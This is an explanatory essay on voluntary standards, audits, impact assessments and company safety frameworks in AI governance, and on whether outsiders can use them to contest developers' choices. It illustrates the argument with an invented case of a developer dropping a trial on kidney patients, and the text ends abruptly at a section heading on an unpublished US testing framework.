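# Voluntary standards, audits and published impact assessments in AI governance, and their limits

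## What soft law is and why AI is governed by it

AI governance consists of the rules and institutions that shape how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it is hard law, meaning binding statutes and regulations that carry a penalty or a remedy. Much more of it is soft law, meaning rules that state what an organisation should do but that no government or court can directly enforce. Soft law includes ethical principles, technical standards, professional codes, certification schemes, the pledges AI companies make to governments, and the safety policies they write for themselves.

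Defenders of soft law argue that it can hold companies to account as well as guide them. They say that public standards, published studies of a system's likely effects and independent audits let outsiders challenge a developer (the organisation that designs, trains and releases an AI system) without waiting for a legislature to act. The strength of this argument depends partly on how binding each instrument is, which varies widely.

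### Degrees of bindingness

Lawyers who write about AI mostly use a single test for soft law. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines it as instruments that "set substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". Political scientists who study treaties have a finer measure. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales that can vary independently.

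Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds someone. It is highest for unconditional duties worded to show an intent to be bound, lower for duties with escape clauses, lower still for recommendations and guidelines, and lowest for texts whose drafters expressly deny any legal effect. Precision is the extent to which a rule settles in advance what counts as compliance. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" requires someone to judge after the event whether the driver complied. Delegation is the authority that the parties give a third party to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. It is highest for courts with binding powers, lower for arbitration and then mediation, and lowest for political bargaining.

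A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three scales. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise, but its signatories delegated almost no authority. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether people obey harder rules more. They also distinguished how binding a rule is from how strict it is. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty, and a precise rule can demand less than a vague one. For example, drivers who normally do 50 may slow down if told to "drive slowly", but will not if the limit is 55.

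The table rates four AI governance instruments on the scales. The ratings for technical standards come from Abbott and colleagues, and the other ratings follow from their indicators.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles (Asilomar AI Principles, 2017) | Low | Low | Low |
| Technical standard (IEEE 7001, on transparency) | Low | High | Low |
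| Government-brokered company pledge (EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025) | Low, but linked to a binding law | Medium | Medium |
| Directive to a government's own departments (US Executive Order 14110, 2023) | High inside government, none outside it | Mixed | Low |

AI researchers and other experts agreed on the 23 Asilomar principles at a conference in California. One is that designers should make sure the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems "align with human values". This is as imprecise as soft law gets, because nobody could use it to tell whether a particular developer complies. A technical standard is just as optional but much more precise, and organisations often follow one because they expect others to.

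The European code is harder to classify as soft or hard law. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how the EU's AI Office consulted companies, academics and civil society groups on it for several months. (Gillian Hadfield is an academic; Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the code's first signatories alongside OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.) Signatories agree, among other things, to publish more about how they test their models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is hard law enforced by a regulator.

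Executive Order 14110 was a different mixture. In it President Biden required every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer, which is a precise instruction, and told most major departments to work out how to address AI's effects in their own fields, which is a loose one. Officials had to obey. Orders of this kind normally give outsiders no right to sue if officials do not, and a later president can withdraw them, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025. (The order was not wholly internal: another part required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government.)

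Low precision matters most when delegation is also low. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a norm is meant to govern then usually interpret it themselves. If a developer promises to release its models "responsibly" and nobody else is entitled to interpret that promise, the developer decides what "responsibly" means.

A text's wording is also not a reliable guide to its force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) coded the provisions of national AI documents and found 94 requirements phrased as "must", most of them outside hard law, and 32 recommendations that had an enforcement route because the body that issued them held enforcement powers. A recommendation from a regulator that can impose penalties may therefore have more force than a requirement in a strategy paper.

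### Standards, impact assessments, audits and safety frameworks

Standards are one of four kinds of document central to the argument about accountability. A standard sets out how something should be done or how well it should perform, as agreed in a recognised body. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards organisations, is a management-system standard. It covers an organisation's procedures for handling AI, so a firm can meet it without anyone having measured the quality or safety of its products.

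An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may affect, how, and what the responsible organisation will do about it. Ideally, the organisation completes it before using the system. Canadian federal departments, for instance, carry out an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into service.

An audit is a check of an organisation or system against stated criteria. In an external audit, someone outside the organisation does the checking. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a bias audit from an independent auditor.

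A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

Standards, audits and impact assessments are soft law only when no law requires them. New York's audit rule is a statute, and a legislature could also make standards and impact assessments compulsory.

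### The case for soft law

Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who worked together at Arizona State University, have made the fullest case for governing AI through soft law. They start with the "pacing problem", the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast governments can respond. In an interview for the Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez explained that new technology needs money and ideas, while a statute needs legislators, the executive and the affected interests to agree. Marchant recalled a private meeting about nanotechnology some 15 years earlier, where US federal agencies told him they would need about ten years to settle the definitions and measurement methods that any regulation would rest on, and that until then they would rely mainly on soft law and existing rules.

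Marchant argues that other features of AI also make it awkward to regulate. It is used in many industries and falls under the jurisdiction of many agencies. Some concerns about it, such as unemployment or the behaviour of a future superintelligence, fall within no agency's remit. Governments also hesitate to slow an industry in which they compete with one another.

Soft law, in his account, avoids much of this. Any organisation can adopt an instrument quickly and revise it without formal rulemaking. Several bodies can try different approaches at once and drop what fails. No statute limits the subjects the instruments may address, and they can apply across borders because their authority does not come from a single state. They can also provide a basis for later legislation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act took its definition of an AI system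 from the OECD's AI Principles, a soft-law text with 47 adherents.

The evidence that soft law is faster than legislation is mixed. A company can write a policy in weeks, but agreement among many parties takes longer. The engineering society IEEE launched its ethics initiative in 2016, and in 2019 Marchant expected its 14 planned standards to be ready by the end of 2021. The EU took about three years to enact the AI Act after proposing it. South Korea's government began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007 and had still not posted a final version online when Marchant wrote.

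The ease of revising soft law is also a drawback, since whoever can strengthen a commitment overnight can weaken it just as fast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* compares soft law to sandcastles, which are quick to build but "don't hold up forever".

Marchant concedes that responsible firms tend to comply while the others stay away, that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and that some programmes exist to give the impression that someone is dealing with a problem. Tournas and Bowman also favour soft law, but in *AI Insurance* (2021) they report the related complaint that token compliance puts firms that take the rules seriously at a disadvantage. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant adapts Churchill's remark on democracy to argue that soft law may be the worst form of governance apart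 from the others. He notes that people were insisting on hard law for nanotechnology 15 years earlier, yet the United States still had no statute specific to it.

That answer works if the realistic alternative is no rules at all. It is weaker when soft law prevents legislation, which Gutierrez acknowledges happens. He recalls that the video-game industry set up its own ratings system to avoid labels mandated by Congress.

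Hadfield and Clark raise an objection that better enforcement would not resolve. They argue that many decisions about AI, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for efficiency, are choices between values, and that in a democracy people who answer to voters should make those choices. When industry writes the standards, private parties make them instead. Marchant would give other groups an equal say in the drafting. That would make the process more balanced, but the drafters still would not answer to voters.

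His forecasts have partly held up. In 2019 he thought it "safe to say" that, barring a disaster, there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. He was more accurate about other places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that half of the twenty jurisdictions it covered had no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany are in that half only because EU law already applies to them directly, but Japan, Switzerland, Kenya and several others had no hard law that covered general-purpose AI.

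### The Arizona State database

Gutierrez and Marchant led the most thorough count of AI soft law, a scoping review, which is a broad search that maps what exists on a subject. *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs* lists three conditions for inclusion. A programme had to fit the definition of soft law, concern the governance or management of an AI method or application, and have been published by 31 December 2019. According to the summary in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the team found 634 programmes and labelled them with up to 107 variables and themes.

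The earliest programme dates from 2001. *Soft law 2.0*, the team's account for the OECD's AI policy site, puts the total for 2001 to 2014 at 20. About 90 percent of all the programmes appeared between 2017 and 2019.

Most of the 634 AI soft law instruments were statements of intent, including 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles. Another 60 were standards, about half of them on autonomous vehicles, and only 16 were certification or voluntary programmes.

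Governments created programmes most often, which surprised the researchers. Public bodies acting alone produced 36 percent of the programmes, and alliances of government, companies and non-profits produced a further 21 percent. In the United States, government and the private sector each accounted for just under a quarter. In Europe, governments acting alone produced just over half, and companies acting alone produced little more than 1 percent. Only a minority of these programmes are therefore corporate self-regulation, which is how soft law is commonly pictured. Company policies may still matter out of proportion to their number, because a handful of firms build the most capable systems.

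The database has limits. The team searched mainly for English-language programmes and used Google Translate for others it came across. Each programme counts once, whether it governs a continent or a single office. The Charles Koch Foundation, a funder of free-market causes, paid for the wider project, as Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose. The most important limit is that the collection stops three years before the release of ChatGPT and before developers began to publish safety frameworks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a later dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies, but the two projects searched in different ways, so comparing their figures does not give a rate of growth.

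The finding most relevant to accountability is that about 30 percent of programmes publicly mention any enforcement or implementation mechanism, according to the Brookings summary. Marchant, writing for the Carnegie Council, reports the same result a little more loosely, saying that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme would deliver on its promise. Some of those may have had private arrangements, but an outsider could hardly have invoked an unpublished procedure.

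The share of programmes with any outside check was probably well below 30 percent, because the team counted internal mechanisms, such as staff training, a dedicated budget or a commitment from senior executives, as well as external ones such as third-party verification. A programme whose only safeguard was staff training therefore counted as having a mechanism.

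## What it takes to contest how an AI system is developed

An enforcement mechanism helps outsiders only if they can use it to object and get a response. Writers on AI use the term contestability for the ability of people outside an organisation to challenge its choices on stated grounds and get an answer that can change the outcome. The idea is much older than AI. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) notes that, besides voting in elections, Roman citizens could control their officials by appealing to tribunes or popular assemblies against abuse and by gathering in the forum to contest what officials did.

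The best-known modern right to contest a decision is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people challenge certain decisions a computer has made about them without human involvement. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that under this right the challenger gives reasons and the organisation has to address them, which goes beyond having a human review the case or registering general opposition to the result.

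### How contestability differs from related ideas

Accountability is the concept most closely related to contestation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

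This definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and participation, which people often confuse with it. Transparency means that information is available, but it does not require any particular forum to examine it. A developer that posts a 200-page test report online is transparent even if nobody reads the report and the developer ignores every question about it. Participation means that people have a say before a decision. Bovens does not count it as accountability, because it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. A developer can survey patients about what a medical model should do, then do something else without telling them why. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) accordingly treat participation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

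After interviewing 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) distinguished descriptive from normative explanations in *Two Means to an End Goal*. A descriptive explanation covers how a system works, for instance that an applicant's debts lowered a credit score. A normative explanation gives the organisation's reasons for thinking it right to use debts in that way. Someone contesting the system needs the normative kind because, as one interviewee put it, a descriptive explanation does not show that a decision "is correct, accurate, and legit".

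Contestability differs from accountability in who can start the process. A developer's board can question the chief executive about a cancelled safety test and dismiss them if the answer is poor. This makes the chief executive accountable to the board, but no outsider can start that process. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in North Carolina's rules for the state's own AI systems. Agencies must notify people who may be affected by their use of AI, but the rules disclaim any right enforceable against the state. Officials owe the duty to their superiors, and a person who never received a notice cannot use the rules to demand one.

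### Contesting a decision and contesting a development choice

Most writing on contestability concerns single decisions. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, for example, the applicant knows about the refusal, has lost something by it and can ask the bank to reconsider. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest such decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle of a fair hearing. They classify possible versions of the right by whether the law sets specific rules or broad standards for contesting, and by whether it emphasises procedure or also creates substantive rights. Their case studies include US laws on disputed credit-card charges and online copyright infringement, where each procedure starts from one identifiable item, such as a charge or a posted video.

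*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. It reports that a majority treated contesting as an appeal after the event, rather than something designers could build into a system.

Development choices are choices about the system itself, such as which data to train it on, how much risk to accept before holding it back, and when to release it. *Position* (2025), which proposes a collective "Right to AI", distinguishes these choices from the system's outputs. Existing rights to an explanation or to contest a decision mostly let individuals correct or clarify outputs, and give them no say in objectives, data practices or risk thresholds. These choices can matter as much as legislation. Schmude and colleagues point out that when a public body automates its decisions, design details such as which data the system uses become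 policy decisions, which outside developers make without public deliberation.

Challenging one decision sometimes changes the system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that such challenges can uncover systemic errors. If a loan applicant shows that a bank's model misreads the incomes of self-employed people, the bank may correct the model for everyone, or it may grant that one loan and leave the model unchanged. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed thought that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests and have less potential to change a system than collective ones.

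Almada (2019) argues in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* that the means of contesting should be a requirement at every stage of a system's life rather than an afterthought. This "contestability by design" covers development, but its purpose is to protect people from automated decisions about them, and nobody may be able to trace a given decision back to a cancelled test or an early release date.

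Development choices are also harder to contest because there is often no identified victim. A developer that relaxes a risk threshold may slightly raise the chance of harm for millions of people, none of whom can show an injury. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that diffuse harms rarely produce organised parties, and the remedies they found in North Carolina fit this pattern. A person depicted in an AI-generated intimate image can sue for damages and for an order destroying the image. The state's AI plan recommends that a human make the final determination when the state uses AI in benefits decisions, but it offers no new way to complain. Claimants keep their ordinary right of appeal, though they may not know that AI played any part. As a partial solution, Kaminski and Malgieri propose a right for affected groups to contest an AI system's output together, strong enough to change the system's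 design or even whether it stays in use.

Timing is another problem, because developers make these choices before anyone has come to harm, while most complaints procedures deal with injuries that have already happened. Bovens also describes accountability as retrospective, but in that account the actor answers for past conduct even if it has not yet done any damage. A forum could therefore question a developer about a test the day after the developer cancelled it. However, the two sides would then be arguing about a prediction. The developer can say that the model will do no harm, and before release nobody may be able to prove otherwise.

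The evidence is also inside the company. Someone who objects to a risk threshold needs documents that only the developer holds and may regard as trade secrets, whereas a refused loan applicant has at least a refusal letter and their own financial records. Kaminski, in *Voices In, Voices Out*, examined several hard-law and soft-law schemes for involving affected people in AI governance, and concluded that none adequately provides the transparency and expertise those people would need. Outsiders also struggle to tell who made a choice that passed through several teams and committees. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands", and notes that courts and regulators often get round it by holding the whole organisation to account.

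### Six conditions for a challenge

The six conditions below reconstruct what the argument for soft law requires for outsiders to overcome these difficulties. They combine Bovens's account of accountability with points from the literature on contesting AI.

1. A public standard gives the challenger a measure of good practice that the developer cannot change to suit the case. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts judge by detailed legal standards. Under soft law, a voluntary standard has to do that job.
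2. A record sets out what the developer did and what it expected to happen. Bovens's account-giving begins with information about tasks, procedures and outcomes. The part about expectations comes from the practice of impact assessment.
3. Timely publication puts the record in outsiders' hands, for instance through a public register, while the developer can still change course. Bovens calls open government and freedom of information prerequisites for accountability. The need for good timing follows from Almada's argument about every stage of a system's life.
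4. An independent check establishes whether the record is true. It corresponds to the work of the auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen whom Bovens groups under "administrative accountability".
5. A duty to answer obliges the developer to respond to the objection with reasons. It is the core of Bovens's definition, and its absence discourages people from objecting at all. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users chose not to appeal against a platform's decision, some of them because they expected no response.
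6. A consequence for non-compliance gives the developer a reason to take the objection seriously. It is the last element of Bovens's definition.

A general statement of good intentions does not meet the first condition. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to explore two unfamiliar AI bills using an AI system that answered questions with citations to the text. When the researchers asked what they would change, most participants responded with questions about how the provisions would apply, including what a bill covered, how its licensing would work and who would enforce it. A standard that leaves such questions open gives a challenger little to cite. Participants also took the citations as a sign that the answers were well grounded but seldom opened the source, which suggests why publication cannot replace an independent check.

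### A constructed example: the dropped test

In an invented case, a developer is preparing a model that advises doctors on drug doses. The test plan includes a trial on 400 cases of people with kidney disease, who often need lower doses because their bodies clear many drugs more slowly. Two months before release, the developer is behind schedule and drops the trial. A kidney patients' group objects.

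Suppose all six conditions hold. Under a public standard for medical AI, developers must test their models on patients at higher risk or justify not doing so. The developer records the original plan, the errors it expected the trial to reveal, and when and why the trial was cancelled, and publishes this record six weeks before release. An outside auditor confirms that no other test covered kidney patients. The group cites the standard in a letter, and the developer must reply with reasons within three weeks. If the reply is inadequate, the body that runs the standard can withdraw a certificate that hospitals look for when they buy software.

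The developer might still win by showing, for example, that its software blocks any request about a patient with kidney disease, so the trial would have tested a use that cannot occur. Contestability entitles the group to a reasoned answer that could change the outcome, but sometimes the right answer is that the objection is mistaken.

The table removes one condition at a time and leaves the other five in place.

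| Condition removed | Where the objection fails |
|---|---|
| Public standard | The developer calls the trial an optional extra. The group considers it essential, and there is no agreed measure to settle the matter. |
| Record | The developer says that it never firmly planned a trial, or that another test covered the same ground. Even the auditor cannot establish what happened. |
| Timely publication | The group learns of the cancellation a year after release, if at all. By then hospitals rely on the model and some patients may have received the wrong dose. |
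| Independent check | According to the record, "equivalent testing" took place. The group cannot find out whether it did. |
| Duty to answer | The developer thanks the group for its feedback and gives no reasons. |
| Consequence | The developer replies that it disagrees, and releases the model on schedule. |

Governments also create feedback channels without requiring officials to reply. North Carolina's 2026 AI plan, as Gaikwad and colleagues describe it, recommends a feedback mechanism to "measure public sentiment and improve tools based on input". The plan would not entitle residents to a reply to their comments.

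### Whether all six are necessary

Each condition matters in the example, but a challenge can succeed without all six. An employee might leak an unpublished test plan, or the developer might admit that it dropped the trial, which would leave the auditor with little to establish. But a group that relies on such events needs luck or the developer's goodwill, and a company has less reason to admit an awkward fact when nobody could have discovered it. The six conditions are better understood as what outsiders need to challenge developers routinely, including those that would rather not cooperate.

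Weaker substitutes exist for some of them. Without a public standard, the group could hold the developer to its own plan, since it said it would run a trial and did not. But this favours companies that promise little, because a rival that never planned to test its model on kidney patients would have broken no promise. A developer could also show its sensitive files to an auditor in confidence and publish only a summary. That would be enough if the summary mentioned the cancelled trial. Otherwise the group would not know it had anything to object to.

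Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens reports that some consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient. He sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose penalties but can be very effective at securing redress. The body that judges a case need not be the one that acts on it. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, the standards body in the example has power over the developer only because hospitals care about its certificate.

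The duty to answer also depends on the consequence, although the list separates them. If a developer loses nothing by staying silent, its duty to answer is little more than a request. The developer must therefore face a consequence both for failing to reply and for giving reasons that do not justify its conduct.

Even all six together might not be enough, because the patients' group also needs time to respond before release and someone who can understand a test record. Kaminski and Malgieri want laws on participation to take seriously the task of building affected groups' capacity, including their access to information and expertise. But an expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed expected that public institutions that handled challenges properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". A duty to answer therefore probably needs some filter, but a developer that ran the filter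 could screen out the objections it least wanted to hear.

The conditions also let outsiders hold a developer to a standard, but not contest the standard itself. If manufacturers had written the standard for medical AI and left out patients at higher risk, the developer could comply fully and the group would have no stated ground for objecting. So Hadfield and Clark's objection to letting private parties write the standards would still apply.

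### Press coverage and public-records requests

Companies often answer journalists' questions even when they have no formal obligation to explain themselves to outsiders. Bovens accepts that an obligation to explain can be informal, as with press conferences, and describes the media as an increasingly powerful informal forum in politics. Bad publicity can also be a consequence of being held to account. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career disintegrated under the negative publicity that followed allegations of nepotism and corruption.

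A journalist could therefore sometimes get the patients' group the answer a formal duty would have secured. But the journalist first has to think the story worth pursuing, and a cancelled trial with no injured patient is a weak story. Gaikwad and colleagues draw on the political scientist Deborah Stone, who argues that accounts of harm are easiest to turn into policy when they identify an intentional cause. News editors may well prefer such accounts too. The developer also controls what it tells the press. Bovens does not count propaganda, or an account that the actor is free to give or withhold, as accountability, so a statement that the company takes safety seriously would hardly qualify. Pressure from the press is also uneven, because a famous consumer brand has more to lose from a bad story than a specialist supplier whose name few patients know.

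Public-records requests are more dependable in one respect, because freedom-of-information laws typically require an authority to respond whether or not the subject is newsworthy. However, these laws generally apply to public bodies, not private companies. If a public hospital had bought the model, the group could ask the hospital for any test reports the developer had supplied, though the hospital might withhold parts of them as commercially confidential. The group could obtain existing documents this way, but the law would not normally require anyone to write a justification for dropping the trial.

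A request can thus partly replace publication, but it cannot replace the duty to answer. The group could combine the two methods by getting the test plan from the hospital and passing it to a journalist. The journalist could then ask the developer a precise question, though the developer could still decline to comment.

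## Standards as a public measure of good practice

Several AI standards might supply the public measure of good practice that a challenger needs. A standard's usefulness to an outsider depends on how precisely it is worded and whether the outsider can obtain it. Both depend a good deal on how people write standards.

### From proposal to ballot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, founded in 2017. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN, with one vote each. These bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time.

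A standard begins as a proposal. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five must commit to participating actively. A working group of experts then writes a working draft, which becomes a committee draft when the group sends it to the national bodies for comment. The group must address each comment, and a contested text can go through more than one committee draft.

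The next version, the draft international standard, goes to a 12-week ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Many national bodies invite public comments at this stage, which is the easiest point for an outsider to intervene. If the draft needs technical changes after the ballot, members vote again on a final text, which they can only accept or reject. ISO and IEC then publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

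ISO's rules call for consensus, defined as the absence of sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. This may help explain why AI standards often require a process but rarely set a limit. Almost any numerical limit on errors would give some delegation a reason to keep opposing the standard.

Other bodies approve texts differently. At IEEE, a draft passes if at least 75 percent of the balloting group votes and 75 percent of those voting approve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published drafts of its AI framework, ran workshops, took comments from more than 240 organisations and decided on the final text without a ballot.

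### Certification

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. An organisation that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, may have checked that the certification body is competent. Since July 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems.

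The audit has two stages. Auditors first read the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the written procedures. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

Each organisation proposes the scope of its own certificate, so a company can put forward one product or division and leave out the rest. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is evidence that the company had a working system for managing AI risks within the stated scope, but not evidence of how any Claude model performed on a safety test.

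### What the main standards ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and staff culture. "Map" means establishing what a system is for, who uses it and whom it could affect. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. The functions break down into 72 specific outcomes. Under one of these, the organisation should determine whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. The framework leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is too much.

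ISO/IEC 42001 turns similar ideas into requirements. An organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality and the information given to users. The organisation can leave out controls if it justifies each omission in a statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing a system's effects on people and society, including when to do an assessment and what to record. It consists of recommendations, so auditors cannot certify an organisation against it.

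IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to something an outsider could test. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief explanation. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Anyone with access to the product can check a manufacturer's claim to meet level 4. But the standard does not specify which level a given product needs, so a manufacturer that aims for level 1 has not broken it.

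Joint Technical Committee 21 of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The committee wrote its own quality-management standard, prEN 18286, instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because the Act regulates particular systems placed on the market, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation.

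The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft to reach public enquiry (the European equivalent of the ISO draft ballot), on quality management, did so in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts that passed the enquiry to skip the usual final vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

| Document | Type | Access | Status |
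|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | Free | Version 1.0 published January 2023, with a formal review planned by 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management-system requirements | Paid | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance | Paid | Published May 2025 |
| IEEE 7001 | Graded requirements for systems | Free | Approved December 2021, published 2022 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 standards | Requirements to support the AI Act | Paid once published | First draft at public enquiry October 2025, main set due late 2026 |

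A freely available text can still change. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. A challenger who relied on those passages would be using text that the government had asked NIST to remove.

### The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the requirement of most interest to people outside a company. It requires an organisation to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the setting in which people will use it. The organisation must document the result and consider it when assessing risks. A later clause requires new assessments at planned intervals and when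 the organisation proposes significant changes.

The standard does not require publication, so a developer that shows its assessments only to its auditor still complies. It says that, where appropriate, the results "can be made available" to interested parties that the organisation defines. In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, while "can" only states that something is possible.

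Suppose the developer that dropped the kidney trial in the invented example holds a certificate that covers its drug-dosing model. The patients' group could complain to the certification body that the developer had never assessed the model's effects on patients, or had not repeated the assessment after a significant change. The rules for certification bodies require a public procedure for handling complaints about the organisations they certify. If the auditors had missed a real gap, the developer might have to close it to keep the certificate.

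The group could not use the clause to demand the trial. The standard does not require a test on any particular group of patients or set a maximum rate of dosing errors. If the developer assessed the risk to people with kidney disease, judged it acceptable and wrote that down, it has complied with the clause, even if most kidney specialists would disagree. The group also has no right to see the assessment, so it would have to complain without knowing what the assessment contains. One of the annex's controls is a way for outsiders to report harm from a system, but it does not entitle them to an answer.

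The clause is therefore useful against a developer that did no assessment at all, and much weaker against one that did a poor assessment.

### Objections to relying on standards

That weakness is common to management-system standards, because they cover procedures rather than results. Defenders of these standards reply that good procedures tend to improve results, and there is some evidence for this from ISO 14001, the older standard for environmental management. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared US industrial sites and found that certified sites reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. The comparison was possible because US law makes many factories report toxic emissions, certified or not. No comparable public record of harm exists for AI systems, so it would be hard to tell whether ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar effect.

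Price is a more practical barrier. ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, and it refers readers to other standards that cost extra. Standards bodies say that sales fund their work and that making the texts free would leave them more dependent on industry or government money. IEEE has nevertheless made several standards in its AI ethics series, including IEEE 7001, free to read.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in March 2024. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The Court held that harmonised standards, which the Commission requests to support a law, form part of EU law, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission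 to disclose the four. It reasoned in part that people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law, and a challenger would use it for the same purpose.

The judges did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted, and they did not require standards bodies to put their catalogues online. People can ask the Commission for a standard under the EU's rules on access to documents. The ruling should help outsiders obtain the AI Act standards once the Commission accepts them as harmonised. It does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, which remains an ordinary commercial publication unless it becomes a harmonised standard. In December 2024, ISO and IEC took the Commission to the EU's General Court to contest the release of standards containing their text.

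People who can afford to buy a standard may still have had no part in writing it. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, counted 143 members of the European AI committee and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. The standards bodies reply that national bodies vote on what the experts draft, and that EU law reserves a place for consumer, trade-union, environmental and small-business organisations, which can get public money to attend. But these organisations have no vote, and much of the influence lies with whoever can spare staff for years of meetings, which a large company can do far more easily than a charity with two policy officers. The fast-track procedure of October 2025 also removed one of the later chances to object.

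Even a balanced committee would not satisfy some critics. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation, where the experts know engineering better than fundamental rights. The drafters of a standard on bias in hiring software, for example, have to decide which groups to compare, which kinds of error matter, and how large a difference between men and women is tolerable. Statisticians have no special authority to settle such questions about discrimination.

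The usual reply is that legislators have already settled the principles and the committee only works out how to apply them. That is fair for questions such as how to format a log file, but setting a threshold for bias is a political question. A committee can avoid it by letting each developer set its own threshold and requiring a written justification. Challengers then have no fixed measure to cite. A precise threshold would help them more, but it would also make it harder to answer Hadfield and Clark's complaint that private parties are choosing between public values.

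### The unpublished US testing framework

Despite these faults, anyone can at least buy ISO/IEC 42001, unlike the US government's standard for testing advanced AI models before release, which is not available to the public.

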